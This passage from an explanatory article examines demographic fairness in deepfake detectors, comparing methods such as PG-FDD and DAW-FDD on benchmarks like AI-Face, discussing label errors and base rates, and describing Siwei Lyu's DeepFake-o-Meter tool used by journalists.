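| FF++ | 31.31 | 14.06 | 21.52 | 10.63 | 92.77 | 97.46 | 97.10 | 98.28 |
| Celeb-DF | 27.55 | 22.31 | 27.81 | 10.62 | 62.66 | 69.55 | 71.73 | 74.42 |
| DFD | 35.14 | 34.02 | 42.66 | 26.08 | 74.34 | 71.42 | 81.88 | 84.82 |
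| DFDC | 52.77 | 45.14 | 53.07 | 40.73 | 56.72 | 59.96 | 60.03 | 61.47 |

PG-FDD had the lowest summed FPR deviation and the highest AUC on every dataset. Compared with DAW-FDD, it reduced the deviation by 52% on Celeb-DF, 23% on DFD and 10% on DFDC. Over five training runs, the average reductions were 10.4, 7.6 and 5.8 points, each at least about three standard errors if the runs are independent. The deviation was also lower on all three unseen datasets when Lin and colleagues replaced Xception with ResNet-50 or EfficientNet-B3. Chance differences between training runs are therefore unlikely to explain the lower deviation.

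UCF's results on DFD show that better detection does not guarantee fairness. UCF had a much higher AUC than ordinary training, but also a larger deviation. Adding the DAW-FDD loss made its fairness scores even worse.

The large improvement on Celeb-DF is based on only three of the eight intersectional groups: Black men, white women and women in the "other" category. Lin and colleagues show no false positive rates there for the remaining five. The gap in false positive rates among the three fell from 20.6 points with DAW-FDD to 9.3 with their method.

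With Xception, DAW-FDD did better than PG-FDD on one measure, the demographic parity gap on Celeb-DF (11.65 points against 15.04). Over five runs the order reversed, with means of 16.17 for DAW-FDD and 13.52 for PG-FDD, but the results varied too much to give either method a clear lead. On the DFDC, the five-run means for the largest equalized-odds gap were nearly equal (35.07 and 35.03).

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of PG-FDD one at a time. The table shows the summed FPR deviation for each version.

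| Version | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PG-FDD | 10.62 | 26.08 | 40.73 |
| Without sharpness-aware minimization | 18.56 | 31.34 | 44.91 |
| Without combining demographic and forgery features | 14.72 | 30.08 | 41.17 |
| Without the larger margins for small groups | 14.04 | 29.57 | 42.76 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 13.61 | 26.52 | 41.44 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 12.76 | 26.36 | 44.01 |

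Sharpness-aware minimization made the largest difference on all three datasets. Without it, PG-FDD lost about two thirds of its advantage over DAW-FDD on Celeb-DF and DFD, and nearly all of it on the DFDC. Lin and colleagues did not test DAW-FDD with only sharpness-aware minimization added, so it is unclear how much of PG-FDD's more complicated design is necessary. Most of the other differences are uncertain because they come from single runs. The full method's deviation had a standard deviation of 4.79 points on Celeb-DF and 4.04 on the DFDC, but only 0.94 on DFD.

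Leaving out the demographic features also lowered the AUC by two to three points on DFD and Celeb-DF, which offers some support for keeping them. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*. They train a detector to produce similar features for faces from different groups if both are real or both are fake. In their tests with Xception, this method had a higher AUC than PG-FDD on all three unseen datasets (75.23% against 68.30% on Celeb-DF) and smaller group differences. The method also reweights the training data by group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of suppressing demographic features. *FairForensics* (2026) also aims for features that do not vary with demographics.

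### Weak detection on unseen data

PG-FDD's AUC of 61.47% on the DFDC is only about 11 points better than guessing. Smaller gaps between groups are of little use in such a detector, because one that labeled images as fake at random, at the same rate for everyone, would have no gaps apart from chance.

*Data-Driven Fairness Generalization for Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Eze and Liu, 2024) retested PG-FDD on the DFDC dataset. PG-FDD caught 37.81% of the fakes of men and 44.36% of the fakes of women. Its AUC for Asian faces was 51.78%, barely better than guessing.

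On Celeb-DF, the main problem was false positives. Ezeakunne and colleagues do not report the false positive rates, but their accuracy and detection figures imply them if the test set had the same mix of real and fake images as in Ju and colleagues' tables. On that assumption, PG-FDD wrongly flagged as fake about 58% of the real images of Black people, 63% of those of white people and 80% of those in the "other" category. The gap between Black and white people was only five points, but the detector misclassified most real faces in both groups.

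Cheng and colleagues also retested PG-FDD and confirmed only part of the original result. PG-FDD had smaller group differences than ordinary Xception on all three unseen datasets, but its AUC was 0.3 to 2.6 points lower. Lin and colleagues had reported AUC gains of about 5 to 12 points. Part of the discrepancy comes from the baseline, since ordinary Xception reached 70.91% on Celeb-DF in the retest but only 62.66% in the original paper. Ding and colleagues also write that disentanglement improved fairness on new data but reduced detection accuracy.

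Lin and colleagues name one limitation of PG-FDD, which is that it needs training data from several forgery methods. With only one, it could not separate common signs of forgery from those specific to a method. They consider this a minor obstacle because most deepfake datasets include several methods. They leave for future work a version that does not need such data and can detect images that diffusion models or generative adversarial networks create directly.

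## Later tests and the practical use of detection tools

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on FF++, where every fake is an altered video. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much larger benchmark that also covers faces generated from scratch. The paper comes from Hu's group at Purdue, and Lyu is not an author.

The dataset has 400,885 real and 1,245,660 fake images, about 1.65 million in total. The fakes come from 37 generation methods: those behind FF++, DFD, the DFDC and Celeb-DF, ten generative adversarial networks, and eight diffusion models, including Midjourney. Software produced most of the labels for skin tone, gender and age. Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for four of these detectors, all built on Xception. The intersectional groups combine gender with light,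 medium or dark skin, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary | DAG-FDD | DAW-FDD | PG-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersectional F_MEO | 10.51 | 12.18 | 16.57 | 9.58 |
| F_MEO by age | 27.88 | 15.23 | 45.47 | 14.80 |
| Overall FPR | 12.96 | 14.84 | 16.67 | 10.97 |
| FPR, light-skinned women | 18.93 | 22.76 | 27.37 | 16.88 |
| FPR, dark-skinned women | 11.32 | 20.00 | 16.03 | 11.26 |
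| FPR, dark-skinned men | 8.42 | 10.58 | 10.80 | 7.30 |
| FPR, children under 15 | 36.83 | 26.95 | 56.69 | 22.77 |
| FPR, adults aged 25 to 44 | 8.95 | 11.72 | 11.23 | 7.97 |
| AUC | 98.58 | 98.77 | 97.81 | 99.17 |

For all four detectors, the intersectional F_MEO (the largest equalized-odds gap) is the difference in false positive rate (FPR) between light-skinned women and dark-skinned men. DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD had narrowed the FPR gap in every in-domain test of 2023, but here they widened it. The DAG-FDD detector also wrongly flagged dark-skinned women far more often than the detector with ordinary training did.

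The way the benchmark implemented the two methods may have contributed. Lin and colleagues list the original code as unpublished, although Ju and colleagues link to a repository. Lin's team wrote its own versions, kept the original papers' default settings instead of tuning them to the new data, and used batches of 128 images instead of 640. Light-skinned men account for about 4,600 of some 1.3 million training images, so about 64% of random batches of 128 contain none. In those batches, DAW-FDD has no loss for that group to act on.

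PG-FDD's lead over ordinary training is small. The published rates for light-skinned women are consistent with a test set of 391 real images, of which ordinary training got 74 wrong, PG-FDD 66 and DAW-FDD 107. The eight-image difference between ordinary training and PG-FDD could easily be chance, but DAW-FDD's higher count is harder to explain that way.

UnivFD, which has no fairness training, had the lowest intersectional F_MEO of all 12 detectors, at 6.12 points. It adds one trained layer to CLIP, a network that learned from pairs of images and captions. But UnivFD wrongly flagged 15.9% to 22.0% of real faces, depending on the group, and PG-FDD had a lower rate for every group, so no group in the test benefited from UnivFD's smaller gap.

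Differences between age groups were larger than those between genders or skin tones. DAW-FDD labeled more than half of the real images of children as fake. Lin and colleagues attribute the high error rates for children and light-skinned people to the small number of images of these groups in the dataset. That does not explain the gender difference, because the detectors wrongly flagged women more often even though the dataset is roughly balanced between men and women.

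### How stable the ranking is

Lin and colleagues also trained the detectors on smaller samples of the same data. The table shows the intersectional F_MEO for each sample size.

| Share of training images | Ordinary | DAG-FDD | DAW-FDD | PG-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.75 | 15.22 | 14.81 | 16.52 |
| 40% | 13.45 | 12.78 | 17.01 | 13.20 |
| 60% | 11.55 | 12.55 | 15.94 | 5.43 |
| 80% | 19.49 | 11.23 | 13.60 | 10.52 |
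| 100% | 10.51 | 12.18 | 16.57 | 9.58 |

All three fairness methods beat ordinary training by a wide margin with 80% of the data, but only PG-FDD does with all of it. The gap for ordinary training nearly halves between those two sizes, and 25% more data is unlikely to have caused such an abrupt change. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and it makes the main ranking of the four detectors unreliable. PG-FDD has the best record, with a smaller gap than ordinary training at four of the five sizes.

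Lin and colleagues then cropped, rotated, blurred and compressed the test images and changed their color and brightness. These changes made detection worse but did not always widen the differences between groups. DAW-FDD, for example, was fairer on rotated images.

The benchmark also includes three datasets that were not used to train the detectors. One of them, Casual Conversations v2, consists only of real recordings of people who stated their own gender. Detectors with ordinary training wrongly flagged 13.5% of these images as fake, compared with 16.1% for DAG-FDD, 15.3% for DAW-FDD and 7.1% for PG-FDD. The difference between men and women was 1.0 percentage point with ordinary training and 4.7 with DAW-FDD. On DF-Platter, a set of deepfake videos, DAG-FDD more than doubled the gender F_EO, from 9.8 to 22.2. On GenData, a set of generated faces, all three fairness methods reduced it. Lin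 and colleagues conclude that no current detector is reliable on new datasets like these.

### Retests and newer methods

A retest in *FairReL* is more favorable to DAW-FDD. *FairReL* trained the detectors on FF++ and fixed each one's threshold at the level where it caught 90% of the fakes in the FF++ validation data. A fixed threshold makes it harder for a detector to narrow its gaps simply by labeling fewer images as fake. Compared with ordinary Xception, DAW-FDD reduced the summed FPR deviation from 25.43 to 15.11 points on Celeb-DF, from 29.20 to 18.23 on DFD and from 48.89 to 43.26 on the DFDC. Its AUC was 0.5 to 3.1 points lower. PG-FDD had a smaller deviation than DAW-FDD on all three datasets and a higher AUC than ordinary training.

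In a harder test, Brown and Russell trained Xception on FF++ without the fakes made by Face2Face, a method that transfers one person's expressions to another's face, then tested it only on real videos and Face2Face fakes. Accuracy was 41.4% with ordinary training, 47.5% with DAG-FDD, 39.0% with DAW-FDD and 50.4% with PG-FDD. PG-FDD was the most accurate of these four but had by far the largest FPR gap, 69.2 points compared with 34.6 for ordinary training. None of the four would be accurate enough for practical use.

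The best result on AI-Face so far comes from Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*. Their method trains Xception on batches that sample the six groups equally. In each batch it first sorts the groups into sets whose losses differ as much as possible. It then updates the detector with a penalty:

penalty = Σ (slope of the loss of set k at w = 1)², summed over all sets k

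Here w is a number that multiplies all the detector's outputs for a set. If the detector is too confident or too cautious on one set, changing w would lower that set's loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero and the penalty grows. Another term penalizes the largest difference between groups in the average fake score that real images receive.

Ezeakunne and colleagues found that the second term works only with the first, the invariance penalty. Without that penalty, the detector learned to label every image as fake, which gives all groups the same FPR of 100%. The full method had an F_MEO of 1.46 points for intersectional groups and 1.13 points by age, with an overall FPR of 2.39% and an AUC of 99.42%.

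Much of this narrowing reflects the general fall in false positives. The highest group FPR was about 3.4%, still roughly 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.3 times for PG-FDD. The choice of training checkpoint may also make the result look slightly better than it is. Ezeakunne and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best fairness score, 6.09. The published test results have the same score, which suggests they used the test images to choose. The next checkpoint scored 6.35, so the effect is probably small.

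On the individual video datasets within AI-Face, the method's F_MEO was much larger: 5.55 points on DFD, 7.83 on Celeb-DF, 14.67 on the DFDC and 24.11 on FF++. It was still the lowest of the 11 detectors on all four. Ezeakunne and colleagues acknowledge that the test images, though held out, come from sources the detector trained on, so they do not test transfer to data from new sources. Some groups are also very small. Three other detectors had an F_MEO of exactly 87.50 on Celeb-DF, which is consistent with a group of only eight images.

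Another detector, proposed in *FairReL* in 2026, had smaller gaps than PG-FDD on all three unseen datasets. *FairForensics*, from the same year, uses text descriptions of demographic groups in training. Also in 2026, Brown and Russell proposed a small network that corrects a finished detector's scores without demographic labels.

### Errors in demographic labels

These comparisons all depend on demographic labels, most of which come from software. To check their own labels, Lin and colleagues asked three people to label random samples of the images and treated the majority label as correct. The gender labels in AI-Face were correct for 91.2% of the sampled images from Celeb-DF and 92.3% of those from DFD. The older annotations by Xu and colleagues were correct for 89.6% and 70.9%. Ju and colleagues used those older annotations, so perhaps three in ten of the gender labels behind their DFD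 results are wrong.

Random labeling errors make gaps look smaller than they are. If two groups are equally large and a share e of the labels in each is wrong, then:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If the actual false positive rates for two groups are 5% and 15%, the gap is 10 points. Random errors in 10% of the group labels reduce the measured gap to 8 points, and errors in 29% reduce it to 4.2 points. Errors that are not random can shift the gap in either direction, for example when software more often mislabels the same faces the detector gets wrong.

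Lighting can change the skin-tone labels, because the software matches the dominant skin color in each image to the nearest of ten shades on the Monk scale. Only 0.97% of the images fall into the three lightest shades, although many of the real photographs come from IMDb and Wikipedia. This suggests that the software places many white people in the medium group. The high FPR for "light-skinned" women may therefore partly reflect unusually bright photographs, and it does not contradict the earlier findings of high rates for Asian and Black faces. The published check against human labels covers gender and age but not skin tone.

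Ezeakunne and colleagues instead write that earlier detectors have the highest false positive rates for dark-skinned groups. This is true of EfficientNet-B4, which wrongly flagged 33.0% of real faces of dark-skinned women, but DAG-FDD and PG-FDD have their highest rates for light-skinned women.

### The two harms

When a detector labels real media as fake, a platform may remove it, or people may dismiss it as evidence. Brown and Russell warn that such errors could silence minorities, and that biased identity checks could restrict access to banking and government services, but they do not document any cases. AI-Face and the 2026 retests also measured detectors on research datasets, and none of them audited a detector in use in a newsroom, a court or an identity check.

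When a detector labels a fake as real, the person it shows may have to answer for something that never happened. Dinki calls this error perhaps more damaging than labeling a real image as fake. Ju and colleagues give priority to reducing the second error, the false positive, because real images outnumber fakes on social media. *FairReL* adds that a false positive "can directly harm innocent users". A missed fake can also harm innocent people, such as the person shown in a fake pornographic video. The argument that real images are more common is stronger, but it depends on where people use the detector.

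Suppose a platform checks 10,000 real images and 100 fakes with a detector that catches 95% of fakes. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 95 fakes and 500 real images, so 16% of the flagged images are fake. At a false positive rate of 10%, it flags 1,000 real images, and only 9% of the flagged images are fake. If these are the rates for two groups, a flag is poor evidence that an image is fake in either group, but it is wrong more often in the group with the higher rate.

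The balance changes when most of the images are fake. The table compares the platform with a service that receives 1,000 real images and 9,000 fakes.

| Images checked | FPR | Fake verdicts that are correct | Real verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real, 100 fake | 5% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 real, 100 fake | 10% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 real, 9,000 fake | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| 1,000 real, 9,000 fake | 10% | 99% | 67% |

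Doubling the FPR hardly matters for the service. The main danger is the 450 fakes it labels as real, so differences between groups in TPR matter more there than differences in FPR.

### Journalists and the DeepFake-o-Meter

Lyu's own public tool, the DeepFake-o-Meter, may be closer to the second case. It is a free website that runs detectors on images, videos and audio. Ju, Sun and colleagues present it in *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (2024) as both a service for the public and a way for researchers to compare algorithms on the same input. According to the University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), the site received more than 6,300 submissions between November 2023 and September 2024, and users suspected that nearly 90% of them were fake. Those suspicions may be wrong in some cases, but fakes are probably much more common among these uploads than on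 social media as a whole.

Users choose from a list of algorithms, and each one returns a percentage likelihood that AI generated the content. The tool gave a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice a 69.7% likelihood of being AI-generated, the most accurate result among four free detectors that the journalism institute Poynter tried. Lyu told the University at Buffalo, "We do not make strong claims about the uploaded content", and he leaves the decision to the user.

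To make that decision well, a user would need to know how often each detector is wrong about people like the one in the image. According to the university's article, the site lists each algorithm's accuracy, running time and year, among other details, but the article does not mention error rates by group. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for those rates because a detector can be accurate overall and still have a high FPR. The article also does not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether DAG-FDD or DAW-FDD is among them.

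Lyu says one advantage of the tool is that running several detectors protects users against the errors of any one of them. This helps less when the detectors share a weakness, and the five that Hazirbas and colleagues checked seemed to perform worse on people with darker skin.

Journalists also send material directly to Lyu, about once a week according to the University at Buffalo's *For spotting deepfakes, journalists turn to AI expert Siwei Lyu* (2023). Agence France-Presse, for example, asked him about pictures of Biden and Kamala Harris embracing. Lyu ran them through several detectors, but the proof he gave the agency was visible without them, since Harris appeared to have six fingers on one hand.

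Lyu and his students inspect every item themselves and include their observations in the report to the journalist. In a fake video of Senator Rand Paul in a bathrobe, the algorithms flagged badly spliced steps but missed an oddly curved thumb. Human checks can catch some errors that affect certain groups more than others, but they are practical only for small numbers of items, not for a platform that screens millions of images.

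### Lyu's case for fair detectors and better data

In an article for The Conversation, which Nieman Lab republished, Lyu and Ju argue that the public will accept AI only if it is both fair and accurate. They write that undetected deepfakes damage trust, as chatbots' false statements do, and that designers should treat demographic fairness as a core part of an algorithm. Ju told Dinki that researchers had hurried to build detectors because deepfakes were so disruptive, and that tools made for a good cause can still have "collateral consequences".

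Lyu told Dinki that the "fundamental solution" is to improve dataset quality, and that algorithms should incorporate fairness in the meantime. But better data is expensive, and Ju and colleagues point out that a dataset balanced by gender may still be unbalanced in other ways.

Later experiments partly support his view. *FairForensics* reports that detectors trained on demographically balanced data tend to have smaller gaps. In a small-scale test by Ezeakunne and colleagues, sampling the groups equally reduced the intersectional F_MEO from 17.18 to 14.32 points. Their full method reduced it to 6.49, mostly through changes to the training loss.

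The content of the training data seems to matter more for fairness than the amount. In AI-Face, more training images generally improved detection but did not consistently improve fairness. When Lin and colleagues kept the number of training images constant and raised the proportion of real ones, most detectors became fairer. Deepfake datasets usually contain far more fakes than real images, so collecting more real footage of underrepresented people could address both this imbalance and the demographic one.

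The DeepFake-o-Meter could supply some of this material, because users can allow Lyu's lab to train detectors on their uploads. These uploads would show the lab what circulates online, but people mostly upload what they already suspect is fake, so the lab would have to look elsewhere for most real images of the people whom detectors misjudge most often.
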